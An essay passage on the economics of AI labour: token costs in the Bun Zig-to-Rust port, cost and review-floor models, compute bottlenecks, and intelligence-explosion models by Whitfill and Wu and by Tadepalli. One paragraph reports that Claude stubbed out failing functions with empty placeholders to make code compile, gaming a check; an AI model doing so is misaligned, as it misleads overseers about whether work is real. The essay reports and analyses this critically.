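This project's AI probably cost about a sixth of what people would have cost for the same work. But its tokens cost about $8,300 a week, almost twice the $4,300 a week that Tunguz's senior engineer costs, so anyone who compared only those two numbers would have found this bill alarming too.

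### The Bun port

Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig into Rust in 11 days. He estimates that a small team would have needed a year. Willison (2026) quotes an estimated price of $165,000 for the tokens, though Anthropic's staff don't have to pay for them.

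If Sumner's time costs $500,000 a year, 11 days of it add $15,000, for a total of $180,000. A team of three to five people at $224,000 each would cost between $672,000 and $1.1 million, so the cost ratio is between 0.16 and 0.27. The $180,000 leaves out any work that Sumner and his colleagues did on the port afterwards. The tokens cost $15,000 a day, about 24 times the daily cost of Tunguz's engineer.

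The speed may have been worth more than the saving. Sumner writes that a rewrite by hand would have meant a year without new features or bug fixes, which he did not consider realistic. Toub likewise describes a rewrite of this size as unaffordable before agents. So the human cost in these ratios, as with Claude's 800 fixes at Anthropic, is for work that nobody was going to pay people to do.

Both projects also suited AI unusually well. Engineer's Codex notes that in a rewrite the old program serves as the specification for the new one, although agents may miss undocumented behaviour. Bun already had a test suite with a million checks that worked regardless of the language Bun was written in.

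### When a firm should switch to AI

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, include the cost of checking in a rule for when firms adopt AI. They consider a task that takes a person one hour. A firm gives it to AI if the computing and the human review together cost no more than the hour's wage:

p × k ÷ γ + w × v ≤ w

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| w | Hourly wage | $100 |
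| p | Price of a unit of computing | $2 per chip-hour |
| k | Computing the task requires, including retries, before adjusting for efficiency | 20 chip-hours |
| γ | Efficiency of the AI; doubling it halves the computing needed | 1 |
| v | Hours of human review and correction for each acceptable result | 0.25 |

In this example, computing costs $40 and 15 minutes of review cost $25. The total is $65, so the firm uses AI. Solving the rule for k gives the most demanding task that is worth automating:

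k* = γ × (1 − v) × w ÷ p

Here the cutoff, k*, is 1 × 0.75 × 100 ÷ 2, or 37.5 chip-hours. A task that needs that much computing costs $75 for the chips and $25 for review, which equals the $100 wage. Firms automate every task below the cutoff and leave the rest to people, much as computers take over the lower part of Hanson's ranking of jobs.

Doubling the AI's efficiency or halving the price of computing doubles the cutoff to 75 chip-hours. Doubling the review time to half an hour lowers it from 37.5 to 25. If review takes as long as doing the task, the cutoff is zero, and the firm doesn't use AI at any positive price of computing.

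The rule assumes that the firm can start using AI without first changing its operations. Esposito and Zhang note that if the firm has to rebuild its systems, the savings must also cover that investment.

### The cost that cheaper tokens can't lower

Dividing the total cost by the wage gives a cost ratio of p × k ÷ (γ × w) + v. Better software and cheaper chips shrink the first term, but the ratio never falls below v. The table shows this for a task that would take a person an hour at $100.

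| Computing cost of the task | 6 minutes of review | 15 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1.10 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| $10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| $1 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Free | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

With 15 minutes of review, the first tenfold fall in the price of computing cuts the total cost by 72%. The second cuts the remaining cost by 26%, and all later falls together can cut what is left after that by at most 4%.

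Cohen (2026), in *Our AI agent experience*, describes work already near this floor. Three employees with no experience building websites used AI to build one in three days, after an agency had quoted $60,000. The tokens cost a few hundred dollars. If each employee cost $50 an hour, their time came to $3,600, so free tokens would have lowered the total by only about a tenth. Cohen runs the company AI Economics and argues against limiting employees' use of AI, so he probably didn't choose a typical case.

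Esposito and Zhang use the same wage for the person who reviews the work and the person who would have done it, but reviewers are often more senior. Suppose AI does work that would take a $50-an-hour employee one hour, and a $250-an-hour expert needs 12 minutes to check it. The check alone costs $50, so AI can't save the firm money even if tokens are free. If competition for experts doubles their pay, the check costs $100, and the AI work costs at least twice as much as the employee's.

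The amount of human review varies greatly between projects. In the middle estimate for GitHub, people spent about four and a half minutes for each hour of work they would have done without agents. For the Bun port, Sumner spent about 50 seconds per hour of work replaced, assuming he worked ten hours a day and the alternative was four people working for a year. When people spend so little time on a project, cheaper tokens still reduce nearly all of its cost.

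Review also delays the point at which AI work costs the same as human work, but usually not by much. Suppose the computing for a task costs the same as the wage, and each hour of work needs v hours of review. The computing cost then has to fall to 1 − v of the wage before computing and review together cost the same as human work. At Tadepalli's estimate of 1.17 log points a year for software progress, that takes three months with 15 minutes of review per hour of work, seven months with 30 minutes and two years with 54 minutes. With an hour or more, AI work never becomes as cheap as human work, because the review alone costs at least as much as the wage.

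### When checking costs more than doing

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect checking AI's work to become the main limit on what AI contributes to the economy. The cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing gets cheaper and data accumulate, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience. They call the growing difference between what agents can do and what people can afford to check the "measurability gap", and they divide work into four zones.

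| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Hard to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

The two rewrites belong in the safe industrial zone. In the runaway risk zone, a company can still save money by using AI work that nobody has checked. Its recorded cost then falls below Esposito and Zhang's floor, but some of the work may be worthless or harmful. Catalini and colleagues argue that individual companies will often find this worthwhile, because they keep the savings while others bear part of the risk.

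They also expect the supply of capable reviewers to shrink. People learn to judge work by doing simpler versions of it, so companies that automate junior jobs train fewer future experts. The remaining experts would then be paid more, which would raise the cost floor.

Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI's work creates false confidence, because the checker may have the same blind spots as the AI that did the work. The Bun port offers some evidence on both sides. Sumner had at least two copies of Claude review each change without seeing the reasoning of the copy that wrote it, and told them to look for reasons the code was wrong. They found serious memory errors in code that looked plausible and had passed the compiler, the program that translates code for the computer.

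But when Sumner asked for code that would compile, Claude replaced some of the functions that caused errors with empty placeholders. This met the measure but defeated its purpose, the kind of failure Catalini and colleagues have in mind. Sumner noticed and gave the reviewers a stricter rule, and Claude stopped within a few hours. He also had the million tests, which didn't depend on Claude's judgement. According to a heading in Jovanović's article on GitHub, no human read all 800,000 lines there either.

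So the cost of verification isn't as closely tied to human time as Catalini and colleagues suggest, at least for work that a program can test. But people had already done much of that verification when they built and tested the original software. A lab that asks AI for a new theory of how models learn has no old version to compare the theory with.

### How checking limits the AI workforce

An AI lab can use only as much AI work as its people have time to check, however little that work costs. If an hour's worth of AI research takes six minutes to review, one full-time reviewer can check as much AI work as ten researchers would produce. A lab whose 200 researchers do nothing but review can therefore use AI work equal to that of 2,000 researchers. At $5,000 a year for AI work equal to one researcher's, $100 million would buy the work of 20,000, but the lab could check only a tenth of it. A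 further fall in price would save the lab money without adding to its research.

The limit is far tighter for the largest workforces. If a lab with 1,000 human researchers ran the 1.2 million AI workers from the five-cent example around the clock, its researchers would have about 0.7 seconds to check each hour of AI work. A takeoff of that size is possible only if programs or other AIs do almost all the checking, or if the lab accepts unchecked results.

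Where people do have to check results, the lab's AI workforce can keep growing only if checking gets faster. Cutting review from six minutes to three would let the same 200 people use 4,000 researcher-equivalents, the same gain as doubling the staff. AI could help by writing better tests or explaining its results more clearly, so faster checking could keep the feedback loop going after cheaper tokens had stopped making a difference.

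## Whether scarce computing power limits cheap AI researchers

AI researchers run on the same kind of chips that a lab needs for its experiments. A chip running an AI researcher can't train a test model at the same time, so the lab has to give up some experiments. The true cost of the AI researcher is the value of those experiments, or its opportunity cost, which can exceed both the rental price of the chips and the wage of the person the AI replaces.

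### What an AI researcher costs in experiments

Suppose an AI researcher needs 50 chips, which rent for $2 an hour each. An hour of its work then costs $100, well below the $250 that a human researcher costs. But suppose the lab can't get more chips for months, and the best experiment waiting for chips is worth $10 per chip-hour. Running the AI researcher for an hour then means giving up $500 worth of experiments. At this opportunity cost, the AI researcher costs twice as much as the human, rather than 0.4 times as much.

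This difference disappears if the lab can rent as many chips as it likes, because it will keep renting until another chip-hour is worth only $2. The opportunity cost can also be lower than the rental price. If some chips would otherwise sit idle overnight, running AI researchers on them costs the lab little more than electricity.

Evidence from OpenAI suggests that a leading lab nearly always has another use for its chips. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company restricted work on its Astra models in August 2026, after early signs that they might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, and the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase made up for about 85% of the decrease, so researchers had quickly found other work for most of the freed chips, although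 these figures don't show how valuable that work was.

### What labs spend on chips and staff

The technology news site The Information reported that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $3 billion on computing to train models, $1 billion on computing for research and $700 million on salaries. Research computing cost about 1.4 times as much as salaries, and computing for research and training combined cost about 5.7 times as much.

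Chips also cost far more than people in more recent figures. Epoch AI estimated that the leading labs together employ roughly 10,000 people. If each cost $1 million a year, the total would be $10 billion a year, about what Anthropic alone spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. However, much of Anthropic's computing serves customers rather than research.

Labs also spend a growing amount on running AI for their own researchers. By mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of inference a day, at the prices outside customers pay. Podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that the heaviest tenth of users went from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. In November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported bills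 of up to $23,000 a day.

A researcher on $500,000 a year costs about $2,000 per working day. The median researcher's agents therefore cost about 30% of that, and the most expensive ones cost more than 11 times as much as the researcher. Customer prices probably overstate what OpenAI pays to run its chips. But if those chips could otherwise have served paying customers, those prices are a reasonable guide to the opportunity cost.

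This use of chips can't keep growing at its recent rate without taking chips away from experiments. Emberson measures this use at customer prices in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. If agents used 1% of a lab's chips and their share doubled every month, they would need all of the chips within seven months.

### When a lab would pay more than the wage

Suppose a lab spends $10 billion a year on chips for experiments and $1 billion on research staff, and can't find any more people worth hiring. It considers moving 5% of those chips, worth $500 million a year, from running experiments to running AI researchers. Assume experiments and labour have equal weight in a Cobb-Douglas production function, so doubling either one raises research output by 41%.

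| Cost ratio of AI work | Increase in research labour | Change in research output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | +38% |
| 1 | 50% | +19% |
| 2 | 25% | +9% |
| 5 | 10% | +2% |
| 10 | 5% | −0.1% |
| 20 | 2.5% | −1.3% |

This lab gains from AI researchers that cost five times the wage. The move costs it only 5% of its experiments, while even expensive AI adds noticeably to a workforce that is small compared with its stock of chips. For a small move, the highest cost ratio worth paying is:

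(weight of labour ÷ weight of experiments) × (spending on experiments ÷ spending on staff)

The weights are the exponents in the Cobb-Douglas formula. Both are 0.5 here, so the limit is ten times the wage. With equal weights and OpenAI's 2024 spending on research computing and salaries, the limit would be 1.4 times the wage.

A large chip bill justifies paying more than the wage for AI work only if the lab can't hire freely. A lab that can hire freely keeps hiring until another dollar of pay yields as much research as another dollar of chips. If it still spends ten times as much on chips as on staff, experiments must have ten times the weight of labour in its research. The limit is then the wage multiplied by one-tenth (labour's weight relative to experiments) and by ten (the spending ratio), which is exactly the wage. We can't tell from the published bills how often labs are unable to hire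 freely, because the bills show what labs spend but not how much each input contributes.

If a lab already has more good ideas than it has chips to test them, moving chips from experiments to running AI researchers would slow its research, even if AI work cost a tenth of the human wage.

### Whitfill and Wu's model

How badly a shortage of chips would limit AI researchers depends on whether labour can replace experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, models the rate at which a lab's algorithms improve:

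Rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, K is the computing power for research and L is research labour. F combines K and L into a single measure of research effort, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is below one if researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent φ describes how existing progress affects further progress. Each percentage improvement is harder to find than the last if φ is below one, and easier if φ is above one.

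F has a constant elasticity of substitution, σ:

F(K, L) = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on computing power. When σ is exactly one, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas, K^γ × L^(1−γ).

Whitfill and Wu then suppose that someone invents an AI that can fully replace a human researcher. If each copy needs computing power c, and the lab has computing power I for inference, the lab can run A × I ÷ c copies. If algorithms become twice as good, the 1.2 million copies in the five-cent example become 2.4 million on the same chips. Research labour is the number of human researchers plus the number of copies.

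The model holds the stock of chips fixed, so any intelligence explosion in it would come from software. Whether one happens depends on σ. The last column of the table below applies the conditions to illustrative values of 0.4 for φ, 0.8 for λ and 0.5 for γ.

| Elasticity between computing and labour | Condition for an explosion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Below one | φ > 1 | 0.4, no explosion |
| Exactly one | φ + (1 − γ) × λ > 1 | 0.8, no explosion |
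| Above one | φ + λ > 1 | 1.2, explosion |

When σ is below one, the fixed supply of experiments caps research effort, however many copies the lab runs. Progress can then keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu think this is fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without any AI labour. When σ is above one, the condition for an explosion is that returns to research exceed one. Whitfill and Wu cite a 2024 survey by Ege Erdil and two colleagues, which found that this is possible but that the evidence is mixed.

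Neither the wage nor c appears in any of the conditions. A high c delays the acceleration because the first copies add little to the human staff, but it doesn't change whether an explosion eventually happens.

### What four labs' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared how much research computing each lab used per employee with the price of computing relative to wages. If labs respond to cheaper computing by using far more of it per employee, computing and labor are probably good substitutes.

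The data give an estimate of 2.58 for σ, which means that when the price of computing halves relative to wages, a lab uses about six times as much computing per employee. Its spending on computing therefore triples relative to its payroll.

But researchers may need experiments close to the size of the lab's best models, and those models have grown. If computing gets half as expensive while the largest models need ten times as much of it, an experiment at that scale costs five times as much. A lab that still runs the same number of experiments per employee hasn't replaced experiments with labour, even though experiments have become much more expensive. This suggests that experiments and labour are strong complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other.

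Whitfill and Wu tested this with a second version of the model, in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run, measured as research computing divided by training computing. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. σ can't be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

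| Data | σ with computing power as the input | σ with frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Adjusted computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Neither version is convincing. If computing power alone were the right input, accounting for the size of the largest models shouldn't change the estimate, but it changes it completely. The frontier version lacks data on research computing, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training computing, the proportion The Information reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result.

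Other data are rough too. The employee numbers include people who don't do research, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites. All researchers in the model are also equally able, so it can't show whether a better researcher would learn more from the same experiment.

### A thousandfold fall in the cost of AI labour

The two estimates have very different implications for cheap AI. Suppose a lab spends $100 million a year on AI researchers and has 100,000 chips for experiments. The price of an AI researcher-year then falls from $500,000 to $500, so the lab can run 200,000 AI researchers instead of 200, and the number of chips per researcher falls from 500 to 0.5. For simplicity, the lab has no human researchers, γ is 0.5, and both inputs start at one unit.

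If the inputs are strong complements, with σ at 0.1, a thousand times as much labour raises research effort by 8%. The exponent (σ−1)/σ is −9, and 1,000^(−9) is practically zero, so the labour term vanishes and research effort is 0.5^(−1/9), or 1.08.

If the inputs are substitutes, with σ at 2.58, the same fall in price makes research effort about 330 times as large. The exponent is then 0.612, and 1,000 raised to that power is about 69. The average of 69 and one is 35, and 35 raised to the power of 1/0.612 is about 330.

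| σ | Labour 10 times cheaper | 1,000 times cheaper | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.89 | 2.9 | 15 | 270 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | No limit |

In the basic model, an elasticity just below one rules out an explosion unless φ is above one, but it still allows a great deal of progress. At an elasticity of 0.89, research effort can grow 270-fold before it reaches its ceiling.

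Making AI researchers cheaper to run can also help when the inputs are strong complements, because it leaves more chips for experiments. Suppose AI researchers use 20% of a lab's chips and experiments use 80%. If the same researchers could run on a thousandth as many chips, the lab could give nearly all its chips to experiments and run about 25% more experiments. Reducing the researchers' chip use further would achieve almost nothing.

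### Whether better algorithms also make experiments cheaper

In this model, better algorithms let a lab run more AI researchers but not more experiments. A common objection is that better algorithms should allow more experiments too, since most experiments consist of training or running models. If better software halves the computing power needed for each AI researcher and each experiment, the lab can run twice as many of both. Research effort then doubles whatever the elasticity, and the condition for an explosion becomes φ + λ > 1 in every row of the earlier table. With the illustrative values, an explosion happens even if labour can't replace experiments at all.

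The same reply weakens the evidence that labour can replace experiments. If algorithms were improving, the cost of a given experiment fell faster than the price of renting chips. The labs were then responding to a larger fall in price when they increased their use of computing, which implies a lower elasticity of substitution. When Whitfill and Wu adjusted their computing prices, their estimate of this elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89. That is about one standard error below one, so it doesn't settle whether labour and computing are complements.

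The reply works less well if researchers need experiments at the scale of the lab's largest models. Better algorithms make those models more capable, but training one could still take half of the lab's chips for three months. The lab could instead experiment on models of a fixed ability, which would take less computing power as algorithms improved, but the results might not apply to larger models.

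Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast discussion between James Tillman and Tom Davidson, gives two examples of breakthroughs that help only at large scale. One is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other is mixture of experts, in which a model uses only some of its parameters for each token. If thousands of AI researchers had tested such ideas on tiny models, they might have seen no benefit and abandoned them.

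Efficiency might also improve faster for inference, which runs the AI researchers, than for the training runs used in experiments. When labour and experiments are complements, the input that grows more slowly limits progress, so a large improvement in inference efficiency wouldn't make up for slow improvement in training efficiency.

### Whether more researchers can design better experiments

Researchers can also get more out of each experiment by thinking longer about which ideas to test, finding mistakes before a run starts, and stopping runs that are clearly failing. They can also learn to predict the results of large experiments from small ones, which Whitfill and Wu allow for in their frontier version. If a lab can learn as much from a model a thousandth of the size, it can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. A one-off gain of this kind doesn't affect whether an explosion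 happens, but AI researchers who kept getting better at such predictions could keep raising the limit that computing power sets on progress.

AI agents already do some of this work. According to Udinmwen, agents at OpenAI succeed at 79% of checks on training runs, but at only 25% of complex programming tasks involving inference. OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. Use of agents grew at the same time, but so did OpenAI's supply of computing power, so it isn't clear how much the agents contributed. The company says computing power may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink.

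Some evidence suggests that computing power isn't yet the main limit. Patel reports that METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and that its use of AI for research and development probably caused most of the speedup. AI labour could hardly have had this effect if a shortage of experiments had already made extra labour nearly useless. But well-scoped tasks are only part of AI research, and a lab that is short of labour today could run short of chips once it has a thousand times as much labour.

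### The November 2026 debate

Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed the feedback loop on Patel's podcast (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*) with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. Erdil uses "software-only singularity" to mean a software intelligence explosion in which the amount of non-synthetic data is also roughly fixed. The loop would have to continue through many tenfold improvements before it fizzled out, producing perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gives this a 10 to 20% chance of happening within three years, because he thinks the evidence is too weak to support more confidence.

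Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027, and he expects progress then to accelerate, probably by a lot. He also expects the weaknesses of current AI, such as its need for far more data than people, to disappear fairly quickly as research speeds up. But full automation doesn't by itself remove a shortage of experiments.

Patel, who recently came to expect superintelligence by 2030, compares AI research with mathematics, where AI has made rapid progress on well-defined problems. He argues that solving such problems matters even more in AI research, because labs mainly want to know whether a new method works and need new theories less. But testing one training method on a large model may take thousands of chips, so searching through a huge number of candidate methods could be much more expensive than searching through candidate proofs.

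*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) offers evidence that a fixed supply of human-written data may matter less than Erdil suggests. Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, than better model designs did. The data had improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter it and to produce synthetic data, work that AI researchers could take over. The study used at most about $100,000 of computing, so some useful questions about training are cheap to investigate. It doesn't show that researchers could have discovered those improvements equally cheaply, or that the results hold for the largest models.

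Tillman and Davidson point out that AI companies hold the data needed to settle such questions, and Forethought says their discussion includes the case for publishing them. Records of how much computing power a lab gave each experiment, and whether the result held up in a larger model, would be far more informative than 27 observations based on the assumption that every lab always spent a third as much computing power on research as on training.

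## A 2026 model that separates cheaper AI from more capable AI

Whitfill and Wu's model starts with an AI that can already fully replace a researcher. Real AI systems take over research one task at a time, while the tasks they can already do keep getting cheaper. In October 2026, Tadepalli published a model that separates these two kinds of progress, and used it to examine whether both are fast enough to cause a software intelligence explosion.

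In this model, capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is the research output that a unit of computing power produces on those tasks. If a new AI system writes better code than the old one at the same price, most people would call it more capable. Tadepalli would call it more efficient, because AI could already write code and now gets more useful work out of the same chips. Capability rises only when AI can do a task it couldn't do before. If chip prices stay the same, doubling efficiency halves the cost per unit of human-level work.

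### The equations

A lab has L human researchers and a stock of chips, Z, and neither grows. It divides them among a large number of research tasks. The output of task i is:

r(i) = ℓ(i) + ν × z(i), if AI can do the task

r(i) = ℓ(i), if only people can do it

Here ℓ(i) is the number of researchers working on the task, z(i) is the number of chips running AI on it, and ν is a chip's efficiency relative to a researcher's. If ν is 0.02, 50 chips do the work of one researcher.

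The outputs of all the tasks combine into total research output, R:

R = [∫ r(i)^((σ−1)/σ) di]^(σ/(σ−1))

The integral adds up the tasks, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between them. Tadepalli assumes σ is below one, so a huge amount of work on one task can't make up for very little on another.

Research then raises the level of AI technology, A:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

Better technology in turn raises both capability, α, and efficiency:

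α = 1 − A^(−μ)

ν = c × A^η

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| δ | Overall speed of research |
| λ | How strongly progress responds to research output; below one if researchers duplicate each other's work |
| β | How quickly ideas get harder to find as technology improves |
| μ | How quickly the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks as technology improves |
| η | How quickly efficiency rises as technology improves |
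| c | Efficiency when A equals one |

For example, if μ and η are both one, doubling A halves the share of tasks that only people can do and doubles the work that each chip does on the rest.

### Why neither kind of progress is enough alone

The chips supply X = ν × Z researcher-equivalents. Tadepalli assumes that the lab assigns its people and chips to tasks so as to produce the most research. The next table shows the resulting research output for the lab with 200 researchers that spends as much on AI as on its staff. It uses Tadepalli's central value of 0.61 for σ and gives output as a multiple of what the 200 people could produce alone.

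| Cost ratio | Researcher-equivalents | AI can do 10% of tasks | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 200 | 1.26 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 2,000 | 1.30 | 4.3 | 11 |
| 0.01 | 20,000 | 1.31 | 5.5 | 68 |
| Free | No limit | 1.31 | 5.9 | 370 |

Each row shows what happens when AI becomes more capable but no cheaper. At a cost ratio of ten, the chips do the work of 20 people, whether they concentrate on 10% of tasks or spread out over 90%. Total output can't exceed L + X, or 220 researchers' worth. New abilities help only by letting the lab use its chips on more tasks, and they stop helping once AI can do this share of tasks:

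X ÷ (L + X)

This threshold is 9% in the top row and 50% at wage parity. Above it, the chips are spread so thinly that the lab moves some people back to tasks AI can do.

Each column shows what happens when AI gets cheaper but no more capable. If AI can do half of the tasks, even free AI raises output only 5.9-fold, because all 200 people are already working on the other half and can't do any more. This ceiling is:

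L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

The ceiling rises quickly as the human share shrinks. When σ is 0.61, cutting the human share from 50% to 10% raises the ceiling from 5.9 times the people's output to about 370 times.

### The two conditions for an explosion

Dividing the progress equation by A gives the growth rate of technology, δ × R^λ × A^(−β). Progress accelerates only if research output rises fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

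If capability isn't a constraint and AI does nearly all the research, R grows in proportion to efficiency. Doubling A then raises efficiency by a factor of 2^η, which multiplies the speed of research by 2^(λη). But new ideas also become harder to find, which divides the speed by 2^β. Progress therefore accelerates if λη is greater than β. For example, with λ at 0.8, η at 1 and β at 0.6, higher efficiency multiplies the speed by 1.74 and harder ideas divide it by 1.52, so each doubling of technology raises the growth rate by about 15%.

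The ceiling on output also has to rise fast enough. Since the human share is A^(−μ), the ceiling grows in proportion to A^(μ/(1−σ)), and the same reasoning requires λμ/(1−σ) to be greater than β. Tadepalli expresses both conditions as returns to research:

Efficiency returns = λη ÷ β > 1

Capability returns = λμ ÷ ((1 − σ) × β) > 1

Efficiency returns are the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Capability returns are the number of times the ceiling doubles. In the long run the smaller of the two numbers determines whether progress speeds up, so fast progress in one can't make up for slow progress in the other.

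### The level of cost and its rate of decline

As in Whitfill and Wu's model, neither condition contains a wage. If w is a researcher's hourly wage and p is the hourly price of a chip, the cost ratio for a task AI can do is:

p ÷ (w × c × A^η)

The wage, the chip price and c determine the level of this ratio, and η determines how fast it falls as technology improves. Of these quantities, only η appears in the conditions.

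In a software intelligence explosion, efficiency rises without limit on a fixed stock of chips. If wages and chip prices don't change, the cost of AI work must eventually fall below the human wage. But falling below the wage doesn't guarantee an explosion. If efficiency returns are 0.8, AI work can get a thousand times cheaper than human work while progress keeps slowing down.

The level of cost matters for timing, because it determines how many researcher-equivalents the chips supply at the start. For a lab whose AI can already do more than the threshold share of tasks, a 1% rise in efficiency raises total output by only X ÷ (L + X) percent. It follows from Tadepalli's equations that progress in such a lab accelerates only when:

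Efficiency returns × X ÷ (L + X) > 1

If the lab spends m times its payroll on AI, the highest cost ratio at which progress accelerates is therefore m × (efficiency returns − 1).

| Efficiency returns | AI spending equal to payroll | AI spending ten times payroll |
|---|---|---|
| 1.07 | 0.07 | 0.7 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 10 |
| 3 | 2 | 20 |

Progress starts to accelerate at wage parity only in special cases, such as when returns are exactly two and the lab spends equally on AI and people. If returns are barely above one, AI has to be far cheaper than people before progress speeds up. If returns are high or the lab has very many chips, acceleration can begin while AI still costs several times the human wage.

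### What the data suggest

Nobody can observe A directly, but during steady progress, growth in research labour just offsets the growing difficulty of ideas. Efficiency returns then equal the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research labour. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows by 0.92 log points a year and research labour by 0.86. The labour estimate is based on staff numbers at leading AI labs, which have grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022.

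0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

Each doubling of research effort therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the twofold gain needed to keep progress from slowing.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizons and assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. He then uses 96 METR tasks that people have completed to estimate how much research work consists of long tasks. By this estimate, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before.

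Horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, which is growth of 1.93 log points a year. Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to better software and the rest to bigger training runs, which a lab with a fixed stock of chips couldn't keep making. Together these figures imply capability returns of 3.45, so each doubling of research effort raises the ceiling about 11-fold.

To account for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew the inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges based on published estimates.

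| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of draws above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

Only the capability condition held in 37% of draws, only the efficiency condition held in 7%, and neither held in the remaining 7%. Efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80% of draws, so slow progress in making AI cheaper is the more likely obstacle to an explosion.

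Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are rough and come from past AI development. Learning the rate of efficiency progress alone would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, while learning all the other inputs together would remove only 24%. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

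The finding that capability is less of a problem rests on weak data. Only 15 of the 96 tasks took people more than four hours, and the estimate of how common long tasks are depends on those 15. None took longer than 18.5 hours, while real research projects can last months. When Tadepalli included tasks longer than one hour, the share of remaining work that AI takes over with each doubling fell from 60% to about 30%. Even an AI that can do all of METR's short tasks may be unable to do an equally short piece of research that depends on judgement.

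### How secure is 1.07?

The 0.92 is based on a weighted average of four estimates. The estimate from inference prices gets half the weight because the model is about inference, and the three estimates based on training share the other half. The table shows what each estimate would imply alone.

| What the estimate measures | Yearly gain | Log points | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference prices, net of cheaper hardware | 3.2-fold | 1.17 | 1.36 |
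| Training of language models, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7-fold | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| Training of image-recognition models | 2.5-fold | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Training gains that don't depend on scale | 1.1-fold | 0.09 | 0.10 |

A newer estimate is considerably higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They compared models trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute to estimate how much of the improvement came from compute alone. They concluded that the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year.

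Sixfold is 1.79 log points, and 1.79 ÷ 0.86 gives efficiency returns of 2.1. Tadepalli's average includes a 2024 study that Ho also led, the source of the 2.7-fold figure, rather than this result. Tadepalli uses the newer paper only to check how much capability growth comes from software. If the newer estimate replaced the older one in the average, the returns would rise from 1.07 to about 1.22.

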